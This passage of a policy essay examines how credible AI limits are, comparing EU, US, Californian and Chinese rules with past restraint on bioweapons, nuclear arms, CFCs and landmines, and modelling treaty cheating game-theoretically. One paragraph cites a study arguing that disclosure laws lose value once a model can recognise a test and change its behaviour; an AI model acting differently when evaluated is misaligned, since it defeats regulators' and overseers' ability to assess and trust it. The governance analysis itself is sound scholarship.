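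This adds an outsider who can impose a penalty, which Anthropic's old promise to pause lacked. But the company still writes the plan and can rewrite it. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California acts as the third party in Schelling's house-buying example, but here the buyer can change his maximum price whenever he likes, as long as he announces it. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and the law gave California no power to stop it.

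The penalty is also small. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU could fine the same company 3% or more. The duty may also lead companies to promise less, since a vague plan is harder to violate than a precise one. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version it later agreed with the governor dropped that prohibition and follows California's approach.

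Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, if a company in talks with the European Commission offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. The company then can't withdraw the offer on its own, but the Commission can still release the company from it, just as anyone can release someone from a promise made to them.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Communist Party, issues most of China's binding rules on AI, often jointly with other ministries. Its rules cover recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023), generative AI services (2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (2025). Providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law rank above these rules. The national legislature amended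 that law in 2025 to mention AI, mostly in general terms.

The agency can revise its own rules quickly. In April 2023 it published a draft rule on generative AI that required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted research that companies do not offer to the public. The agency usually has to invite public comments first, but it decides what to do with them. The State Council, China's cabinet, can alter or annul a ministry's rule. Courts cannot strike down a rule, and no opposition party or independent legislature can defend a rule that the leadership no longer wants.

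In practice, these rules still bind companies firmly, and the Party has its own reasons to keep them because they help it control information. But they offer little evidence about whether the leadership would keep a limit that reduced its economic or military power. China's COVID controls suggest how fast it can reverse a policy. The government enforced them for almost three years, then dropped most of them within about a month in late 2022. A Chinese law limiting AI would therefore do little by itself to reassure the United States, and an American executive order would do no more to reassure China. Neither country could rely much on the other's domestic law in place of a treaty.

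### How easy should revision be?

The first two years of the AI Act show why legislators might want AI rules that are easy to change. The EU found that it had set duties without standards, defined a "safety component" too loosely, and failed to ban nudification, a form of abuse that soon became widespread. It dealt with all three problems in 250 days. If the Act's bans had been part of the EU's treaties, all 27 governments would have had to ratify the amendment on nudification.

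Technical limits become outdated even faster. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, after three years a model just under a fixed threshold could match one that had originally needed eight times as much. Some kinds of regulation may also stop working. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and argues that forced disclosure helps when a company is hiding a simple system, but loses its value when a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour. Rost alone rated the six approaches and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it is right, entrenching a disclosure law like SB 53 would preserve a remedy that advanced models can defeat.

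Rules that are easy to revise, however, encourage people to wait and lobby, as the postponement did. If the EU had applied Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay to any loosening of the AI Act, the high-risk duties would have started in August 2026, and the postponement would have taken effect only in July 2028. Companies would have learned that deadlines hold, but they would also have spent nearly two years trying to comply without finished standards. That is a heavy burden to put on them for the sake of credibility, especially when legislators made the mistake.

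An approach with fewer drawbacks is to make rules easier to tighten than to loosen. As a modest example, the Omnibus lets the Commission exempt some products from duties that other EU laws already impose, but only if the overall level of protection does not fall. The EU's courts could annul an exemption that broke this condition. Trahan's federal floor would similarly let states set stricter rules than the federal ones but not weaker ones. Such arrangements can keep a mistaken restriction in place longer, and it is not always clear whether a change tightens a rule or loosens it. They also bind only the lower authority, here the Commission or the states, because the EU's legislators or Congress could remove the limits.

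The case for entrenchment is therefore strongest for rules that depend little on technical facts, such as a ban on social scoring or a requirement that only a legislature may lift a limit on frontier models. Thresholds and testing methods are better left to a body that can update them. The EU roughly does this, although its research exemption may leave frontier development largely uncovered. The United States has set its national AI policy in the form that is easiest to undo.

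The table compares the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who can undo it | Procedure | How fast | Who could stop or delay it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans and high-risk duties | Commission, Parliament and Council together | New EU law | About eight months in 2025–26 | The Commission, a majority in Parliament, or a large enough minority of governments |
| EU compute threshold and list of high-risk uses | Commission | Delegated act | Three to six months after notification | Parliament or the Council |
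| EU enforcement against frontier models | Commission | Declining to act | At once | Nobody directly; the scientific panel can raise an alert |
| US executive orders of 2023 (revoked) and 2026 | President | New order | Same day | Nobody |
| AI Kill Switch Act or Anthropic's draft, if passed | Congress and president | New federal law; officials could also decline to use their powers | Months or years for repeal; at once for non-use | 41 senators for repeal; nobody for non-use |
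| California, New York and Illinois laws | The state itself, or Congress | Ordinary state law, or a federal override | Months | The governor, for state repeal; 41 senators, for most federal overrides |
| A company's safety plan under SB 53 | The company | Publishing a new plan with reasons | At once, with publication within 30 days | Nobody |
| Chinese rules on AI services | Cyberspace Administration and its co-issuers, or the State Council | New ministerial rule or annulment | About three months from draft to final rule in 2023 | The State Council and Party leaders |

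## When have states given up a powerful technology, and did it last?

Older technologies provide better evidence than AI laws about whether states can give up a powerful technology for decades. Several governments have given up weapons they had or could have built, and some later changed their minds.

### Technologies that nobody remembers

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, surveys such cases. Some are long delays. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle was introduced in 1733, and English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others are projects that governments abandoned. Nobody built the physicist Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The United States,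 Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust". In an online comment, Maas put his full list at about 160 candidates, many of which need further study.

He finds many causes, including fear of accidents, treaty commitments, cost, local culture and feuds between officials. Two of his cases are setbacks in AI, neither of them permanent. Early funding and hardware favoured programs built on explicit symbols, which may have delayed neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. In the early 1990s the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

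Maas argues that people underestimate how often states hold back from pursuing powerful technologies. People remember new weapons and failed treaties, but a weapon that nobody built gets little mention, if it was recorded at all.

But many of these technologies may have been bad ideas. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and no obvious target needs a 10-gigaton bomb. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to the masculine image of petrol cars and their appeal for touring, but poor batteries are a simpler explanation. Maas replies that hindsight misleads, because once a state has dropped a project, people tend to assume that it was never viable and that the state would have raced to finish it if it had been. He accepts that some governments stopped because they thought a technology unworkable or too costly, but in a few cases he finds genuine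 concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion.

A few cases are enough to show that restraint is possible, but the forgetting that Maas describes is not evidence that it is common. People forget useless projects as readily as dangerous ones, so a longer list of abandoned projects would not necessarily contain a larger share of real restraint. Cases in which the technology worked and somebody still wanted it are more informative.

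### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. His advisers considered the weapons slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with a nuclear arsenal. The weapons were also cheap, so poorer countries might learn from an American programme how to threaten the United States. The government had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

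The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, extended the ban to other states. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes. The convention provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of violating it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist revealed much of the programme when he defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

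Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. The United States had kept its promise for two decades without convincing the people running the Soviet programme. Better verification might have exposed that programme and weakened one of the justifications for it. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets.

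The American renunciation of biological weapons has lasted, and no government now openly claims a right to have them. It is much less certain how many governments have secret biological weapons programs.

### Abandoned nuclear programmes

By Maas's count, states have undertaken or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa went furthest before stopping. It had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s, then dismantled them as the war in Angola wound down and the government sought to end its isolation. Some historians suspect that the white minority government also wanted to keep the bombs from its successors, in which case it was binding them as much as itself.

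In 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most members from acquiring nuclear weapons and subjects their nuclear material to international inspection. Inspectors could compare records of how much uranium the country had enriched with the amount that remained. South Africa has not rebuilt the nuclear arsenal it dismantled.

Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that worried the other. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian rule, they created a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The arrangement still works. However, neither country had clearly decided to build a bomb, and they were not close to war.

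South Korea and Taiwan stopped trying to build nuclear weapons under pressure from the United States, whose military protection gave them a substitute for a bomb of their own. Such protection is only as reliable as the country providing it. By 1996, Ukraine had sent Russia all the nuclear warheads it inherited from the Soviet Union, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had full control over the warheads, so they might not have protected it, but other governments can still conclude that giving up a weapon is dangerous. North Korea drew a similar lesson from Libya, which ended its nuclear programme in 2003. Rebels with NATO air support overthrew Libya's leader in 2011, but by then North Korea had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb.

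### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later tightened this to an almost complete ban, which took effect in 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones.

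DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, at first resisted regulation. It came to prefer an international limit to an American law that would not have bound its foreign competitors, and it expected to sell the replacements. Some AI companies similarly say they would slow down if everyone did, but they have no obvious replacement to sell.

The protocol also made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Each new member therefore shrank the market open to countries that had not joined. China and India had demanded financial help before they would join, and from 1991 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol.

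Governments report their own CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can check the figures by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, even though reported production had almost ceased. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. The ban has lasted almost four decades, and the ozone layer is recovering. However, no country's security depended on CFCs, so the protocol didn't face the kind of military rivalry that AI has produced.

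### The landmine ban

Landmines keep killing civilians long after a war ends. In 1996 Canada invited governments to agree on a ban outside the usual UN talks, where any state could block a decision. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting Ottawa Treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Members declare their own stocks every year, and campaigners publish an independent survey, but the treaty has no permanent inspection body. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

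Five members that border Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. No humanitarian disarmament treaty has ever lost so many members, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). The remaining members expressed "regret" but had no penalty to impose.

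The treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw and does not let a country leave while it is at war. The five countries at peace could therefore leave before they needed the mines, but Ukraine could not. When Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, the other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

Russia's absence from the Mine Ban Treaty cannot fully explain why five European states decided to leave it, because Russia was already outside the treaty when Finland joined in 2012. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs cites the change in European security since Russia attacked Ukraine (*Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*). A study by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, mainly credits new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the war, but also mentions political changes in Finland and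 the United States. These reasons reflect rivalry more than temptation. Some critics reject the military case, and Human Rights Watch argues that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk (*Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty*, 2025).

Finland's destruction of its landmines has delayed its return to them longer than the law did. In April 2025 its prime minister recommended leaving the treaty, and nine months later the country was legally free to use mines. But Finland had destroyed more than a million of them. Newdick (2026), in *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*, reports that it now has to restart domestic production. Finland plans to make a million mines for about €100 million, with production beginning by 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026) in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*.

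Nine days after that plan became public, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Norway's prime minister met online with leaders from 29 countries to discuss keeping frontier AI under human control. Stubb had defended the withdrawal by pointing out that Russia never accepted the mine ban. Zaghloul observes that states could use the same argument to abandon a limit on AI that a major power refused to join.

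### How the nuclear treaties ended

The main nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow included both rivals but not China. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two sides eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month*. In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had broken the treaty by developing a new cruise missile.

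According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019), Russia first denied that the missile existed, then denied testing it at a forbidden range. In January 2019 it offered to put the missile on display. The United States rejected the offer because an inspector cannot tell a missile's range by looking at it, and demanded that Russia destroy the weapon. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February and left the treaty in August. President Trump had also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had deployed thousands of missiles of the kind it banned.

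Russia then promised not to deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did. It dropped this promise in August 2025, according to Associated Press' *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025). Russia's stated reason, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, was that the United States had made progress towards deploying its own. The promise depended on American restraint, but Russia itself decided when American preparations had gone far enough to end the promise.

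New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine and stopped sharing data. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States detected no large breach of the limits, although Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. The limits largely held for three years without full verification, perhaps because both countries had already planned their forces around them.

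New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year, but Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that the United States never formally answered. It wanted a new treaty that also covered China's growing arsenal, and China refused to take part. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that deployed arsenals could nearly double if Russia and the United States loaded their missiles and bombers fully, though it thinks this highly unlikely. By December there were still no negotiations. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) describes a November promise by Trump, Putin and Xi to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks as "woefully insufficient".

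The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty because it wanted missile defences that the treaty forbade and no longer feared Russia enough to go without them, not because their rivalry had worsened. The treaty, signed in 1972, restricted defences against missiles so that each side would remain vulnerable to retaliation and have less reason to build more missiles. It was to last indefinitely, but either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its "supreme interests". When President Bush gave notice in December 2001, he cited terrorists and "rogue states", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* records, and described relations with Russia as cooperative. A limit on AI could end in the same way if one country gained such a lead that it stopped worrying about how its rival would respond.

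### How AI compares

The table compares the four technologies with frontier AI on features that might make restraint easier.

| Technology | Substitutes | Producers | Visibility of violations | Commercial value | Did restraint last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Few states | Low, because ordinary laboratories look similar | Little | In the United States, yes; the Soviet Union cheated |
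| Nuclear weapons | An ally's protection, for some states | Few states | Fairly high with inspections | Little, apart from nuclear power | In most states that stopped |
| CFCs | Other chemicals | Few large companies | High, because scientists can measure them in the air | Moderate | Yes |
| Landmines | Other weapons | Many | High for use, low for stocks | Little | Not for five states bordering Russia |
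| Frontier AI | Weaker models, for some purposes | Few companies, using chips from fewer | High for large data centres, low for what they compute | Very high | – |

Four cases are too few to show which feature matters most, but they count against some simple explanations. Landmines had little commercial value, yet five states that had given them up reversed that decision. CFCs were worth a lot of money, but companies could replace them. A substitute also has to address the fear that made a state want the technology. Weaker AI models might do most of what a hospital needs, but they would not reassure an army that expects its opponent to have stronger ones.

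Maas thinks past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that AI largely lacks these features, as well as many of the features that helped states agree on weapons bans. He is clearly right about earnings, since companies now sell each generation of models while they build the next.

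He may be too pessimistic about control. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Chip production is therefore more concentrated than CFC production was in 1987, and a few governments acting together could slow the supply of new computing power. They would have much less control over chips already in use, or over trained models, which anyone with a copy can duplicate.

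Those governments are also mostly on one side of the rivalry. Since 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips while leaving its own companies free to buy them. The members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, cut off CFC trade with outsiders while reducing their own use. Export controls without a matching limit at home give China little reason to hold back and a strong reason to build its own chip industry. The more it succeeds, the less useful the present concentration will be for enforcing a limit that both sides might accept.

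## What makes a promise between rival states credible?

Even if Washington and Beijing accepted a limit on AI, nobody could force either to keep it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case, and it vetoed a UN Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, and Russia ignored the Court's 2022 order to halt its invasion of Ukraine. An agreement between great powers therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each must always expect to do at least as well by keeping it as by breaking it.

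### How long can cheating go unseen?

Repeated interaction can make restraint worthwhile even without a court to enforce it. In the earlier table, leaving out the catastrophe, a state gets 3 in each period if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Suppose both states hold back until one discovers that the other has raced, after which both race permanently. Each state values a payoff k periods away at d^k of its full value, where d is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 for a patient state.

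Keeping the agreement gives a state 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − d) in total. If cheating goes unseen for k periods, a state that cheats gets 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards, worth (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d) in total. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, which simplifies to d^k ≥ 0.5, so the agreement holds if payoffs at the time of discovery count for at least half as much as payoffs today.

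If the rival notices a breach after one period, d has to be at least 0.50. The minimum rises to 0.79 if noticing takes three periods and 0.89 if it takes six. Faster detection can thus make up for impatience, which is useful because shortening the delay through inspections is easier than making a government more patient.

The delay that matters lasts until the other side responds to a violation, which can be long after it notices one. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The United States left the INF Treaty five years after accusing Russia of breaking it. If each period is a year, a five-year delay requires a d of at least 0.87.

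A state's d also depends on how long it expects the agreement to matter. If there is a one in five chance each year that a war or a new government will end the agreement anyway, d cannot exceed 0.8, however patient the state is. Some governments may expect AI to transform military power within a few years, and punishment after that would hardly deter them.

An agreement between rivals is harder to keep when a government gives extra weight to the present. Suppose a government also counts everything after the present period at half value, like the agent who planned to abstain and then gave in. It then needs a d of at least 0.67, instead of 0.50, to keep the agreement, even if its rival notices cheating after one period.

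Racing forever is an extreme punishment and a doubtful threat, because both states would rather return to restraint. But a temporary breakdown can be enough to deter cheating. With a d of 0.9, two periods of mutual racing outweigh the gain from cheating if the rival discovers it after one period. If discovery takes three periods, the punishment has to last five.

### A lead that no one can reverse

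All of this assumes that the cheat loses its advantage once the rival responds. Suppose instead that a few periods of secret racing give the cheat a permanent lead. It then gets 5 in every period, before and after discovery, while honest restraint would have given it 3. Cheating is therefore better at any value of d, and a more patient state values the lasting lead more.

If the lead has only a probability q of being permanent by the time of discovery, the condition for restraint becomes d^k(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. With a three-period delay, a q of 0.3 raises the required d from 0.79 to 0.89. Once q reaches 0.5, no state that discounts the future at all will keep the agreement.

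It is unclear whether AI could give such a lead. American companies are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another, which suggests that rivals catch up. But if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a secret programme could turn a small head start into a large one. Even the possibility can tempt a state to start such a programme and lead its rival to suspect that it is tempted.

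A decisive technology need not make agreement impossible, however. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that if monitoring is perfect, a state that cheats gains no head start, because its rival sees the breach immediately and responds as it would have without an agreement. Neither side is worse off militarily for having tried, and both have saved the cost of racing until then. A state that expects to win an open race would still want something in return for giving it up, and in their model the other side can offer it concessions. The difficulty therefore comes from delay in detecting a breach. A delay that is harmless for most weapons could be fatal when it lets one side gain a permanent lead.

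### Paying now and paying later

A state that intends to keep its promise still has to convince its rival, and words alone are not enough because an insincere leader could say the same. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make a promise credible. They can sink costs by taking on an expense now that they can't recover whatever happens, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by exposing themselves to a consequence that follows only if they back down, such as the anger of voters who heard them make the commitment.

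The repeated game shows how these two methods differ. Suppose cheating goes unseen for three periods. One state is patient, with a d of 0.9, and will keep the agreement. Another has a d of 0.6 and plans to join and then cheat. Their rival cannot tell which is which. Compared with mutual racing, lasting restraint is worth 20 to the patient state, while three periods of cheating are worth about 7.8 to the impatient one. If joining requires destroying equipment worth 10, only the patient state will join.

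The sunk cost distinguishes the two states but doesn't change what either wants to do. The impatient state would still cheat if it joined. In this example, a penalty of just over 13, due when cheating is discovered, would be enough to stop even the impatient state from cheating.

A government could sink costs into a promise to limit AI by scrapping advanced chips or closing a military laboratory. Tying its hands is harder, because someone has to penalize it for breaking the promise. Voters may not punish a leader for abandoning a limit if they also want the technology, or if they believe the leader's claim that the other side cheated first. In some political systems, they may have no way to punish a leader at all.

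### Do treaties change what states do?

Ratifying a treaty could work in either of Fearon's ways. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat signalling and commitment as alternatives. A treaty that is only a signal attracts states that were going to behave well anyway, while one that is a commitment makes the states that join behave better.

The best-known dispute about what makes such promises credible concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement. A state that accepts the article promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for things like imports. It cannot formally withdraw the promise, but the IMF does not directly punish states that refuse to make it. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that, after accounting for economic differences, states that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage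 points less likely to impose restrictions than other states. She argued that accepting it put a government's reputation with investors at stake.

Between 1967 and 1997, states that had accepted the article restricted payments in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for other IMF members. But von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, likens this comparison to testing a drug by letting patients choose whether to take it. The IMF generally encouraged members to accept only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among states that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about the four years before acceptance. After using a statistical model to account for unobserved motives, von Stein concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

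Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If governments suffer for breaking a promise, only those that expect to keep it will make it, so a real commitment device should screen. A government may also remove its restrictions before signing to be sure it can comply, in which case the treaty has already influenced it.

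They also disputed the statistics. By their account, von Stein's method had cut the estimated effect from 27 percentage points to 13, but most of the difference came from choices other than her correction for hidden motives, especially how she allowed for the time since a state's last restriction. When they held those choices fixed, the correction reduced the estimate by only about 4 points. Their own method, which compared similar states that had and had not accepted, gave effects close to Simmons's original ones.

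Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger statistical argument, but their result is a weak guide to AI. A state that keeps its payments open does not become easier to attack if its neighbour cheats. Investors also notice new restrictions quickly and can soon punish the state by moving their money.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states can keep their treaties by choosing ones that require little of them. Several scholars had found that states mostly comply with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs and his co-authors compared this reasoning to judging school orchestras by counting their wrong notes, when an orchestra that rehearses less can avoid mistakes by choosing easier music. They called a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they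 would have done without it, and argued that most treaties are shallow.

They illustrated this with a repeated game between two states that would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to support a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts require longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. A good record of compliance with an agreement to share information about AI accidents would therefore be weak evidence that the same states would keep an agreement to stop training frontier models.

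In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader test. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results, and the final analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with the co-author Mathieu Poirier.

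Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature linked to better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties from smaller negotiations seemed to do better, and effects were larger around the time of signing than after ratification.

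The sample excluded treaties between only two countries, such as those through which Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear weapons. The average effect can also be zero even if some treaties worked, as the Montreal Protocol appears to have done. The result on enforcement has the same weakness as the raw figures on Article VIII, because states that agree to sanctions may be the ones that already expect to comply.

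The result on transparency is more troubling for AI, since most proposals for a limit depend on transparency. But the result makes sense in the repeated game, where discovering a breach deters states only if someone responds to it. This may also be why trade treaties did well with or without formal enforcement. Exporters notice a new barrier almost at once, and their government can raise a tariff in return.

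### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fear of a shared disaster can also hold an agreement together. In the earlier table, a large enough risk of catastrophe removed the temptation to race alone. *Climate treaties* can work the same way, and Barrett writes that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". But this requires states to know roughly where the disaster begins.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in Germany, in 40 groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Players could announce targets and pledges before buying, but these were not binding.

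In some groups, everyone knew that 150 chips would prevent the loss. If the other nine players bought 15 each, the last player could save €6 by buying none but would then lose €15, so buying was clearly better. In other groups, the players knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Within that range, each extra chip from the expensive pile cut the chance of the loss by one percentage point. Together with the €0.05, this made the chip worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group as a whole. The chip cost €1, so players who looked only at their own payoff would not buy it.

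When groups knew the threshold, 18 of 20 avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, 16 of 20 groups bought so few chips that the loss was inevitable, and the other four still faced at least an 80% chance of it. The 20 groups with an uncertain threshold bought about 79 chips on average, roughly half as many as the groups that knew it. Most players who didn't know the threshold broke their pledges, whereas 98% of players who knew it kept theirs. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups could be anywhere from €10 to €20, made no significant difference.

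AI looks much more like the uncertain case. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, and experts do not even agree on a range. Governments could write a precise limit into a treaty, but it would deter them less than a known danger point would, because each government can assume that going slightly over the limit will probably be harmless.

There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. The players bought chips only once and could not punish anyone, while states can respond to what others do. And the voters in Balmford and colleagues' experiment coped well with an uncertain threshold, because the software applied their decision to everyone. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* found that behaviour changes sharply around a certain level of uncertainty, with cooperation tending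 to succeed below it and fail above it. Research that reduced uncertainty about where dangerous capabilities begin might therefore do little for cooperation until uncertainty fell below that level, and then help a great deal.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Detection is valuable, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states do not freely allow inspections because an inspector may learn more than whether they are cheating. An agreement has to be transparent enough for one state to trust that the other is complying, but not so transparent that it learns how to attack or outbuild the other. If the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both would be better off with one.

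Britain faced this problem between the world wars. France wanted inspections as part of any limit on armies and air forces. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, feared that inspections would reveal how low Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, which might lead France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. But the great powers did agree to limit battleships. These took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could count them and no inspectors had to enter the country.

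Iraq is a more extreme case. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him personally, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, but Saddam kept obstructing inspectors at the most sensitive sites, and American officials took this as proof that he was hiding something.

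Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. That is doubtful, because UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, usually got prompt access to the sites they requested, and found no stocks of banned chemical or biological weapons. The United States invaded four months after they returned. Inspections can support an agreement only if the inspecting side is willing to accept reassuring findings.

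Negotiators can sometimes design a way around the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors doing the same in America. The INF Treaty instead allowed inspectors at one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership had also decided that its generals' secrecy mostly hid their own incompetence. Vaynman argues in a later book that such political changes, including the arrival of a new leader, can let rivals reach agreements they had previously refused.

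Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. This indicates how much is at stake, but it does not measure how often the conflict between transparency and security prevented an agreement, since states also reject agreements because they expect to win the race.

### A technology for armies and businesses

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma states face when they want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Military aircraft posed this problem in the 1920s. American officials ruled out direct limits on them because nobody could verify the boundary between the civilian and military aircraft industries.

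Military and civilian uses are even harder to tell apart with AI. Converting an airliner into a bomber changed the aircraft, but the same AI model can answer customers' questions and search for weaknesses in an enemy's networks without being modified. A treaty that banned only military AI would therefore require inspectors to watch what every powerful model was doing, including at military and intelligence sites that hold other secrets.

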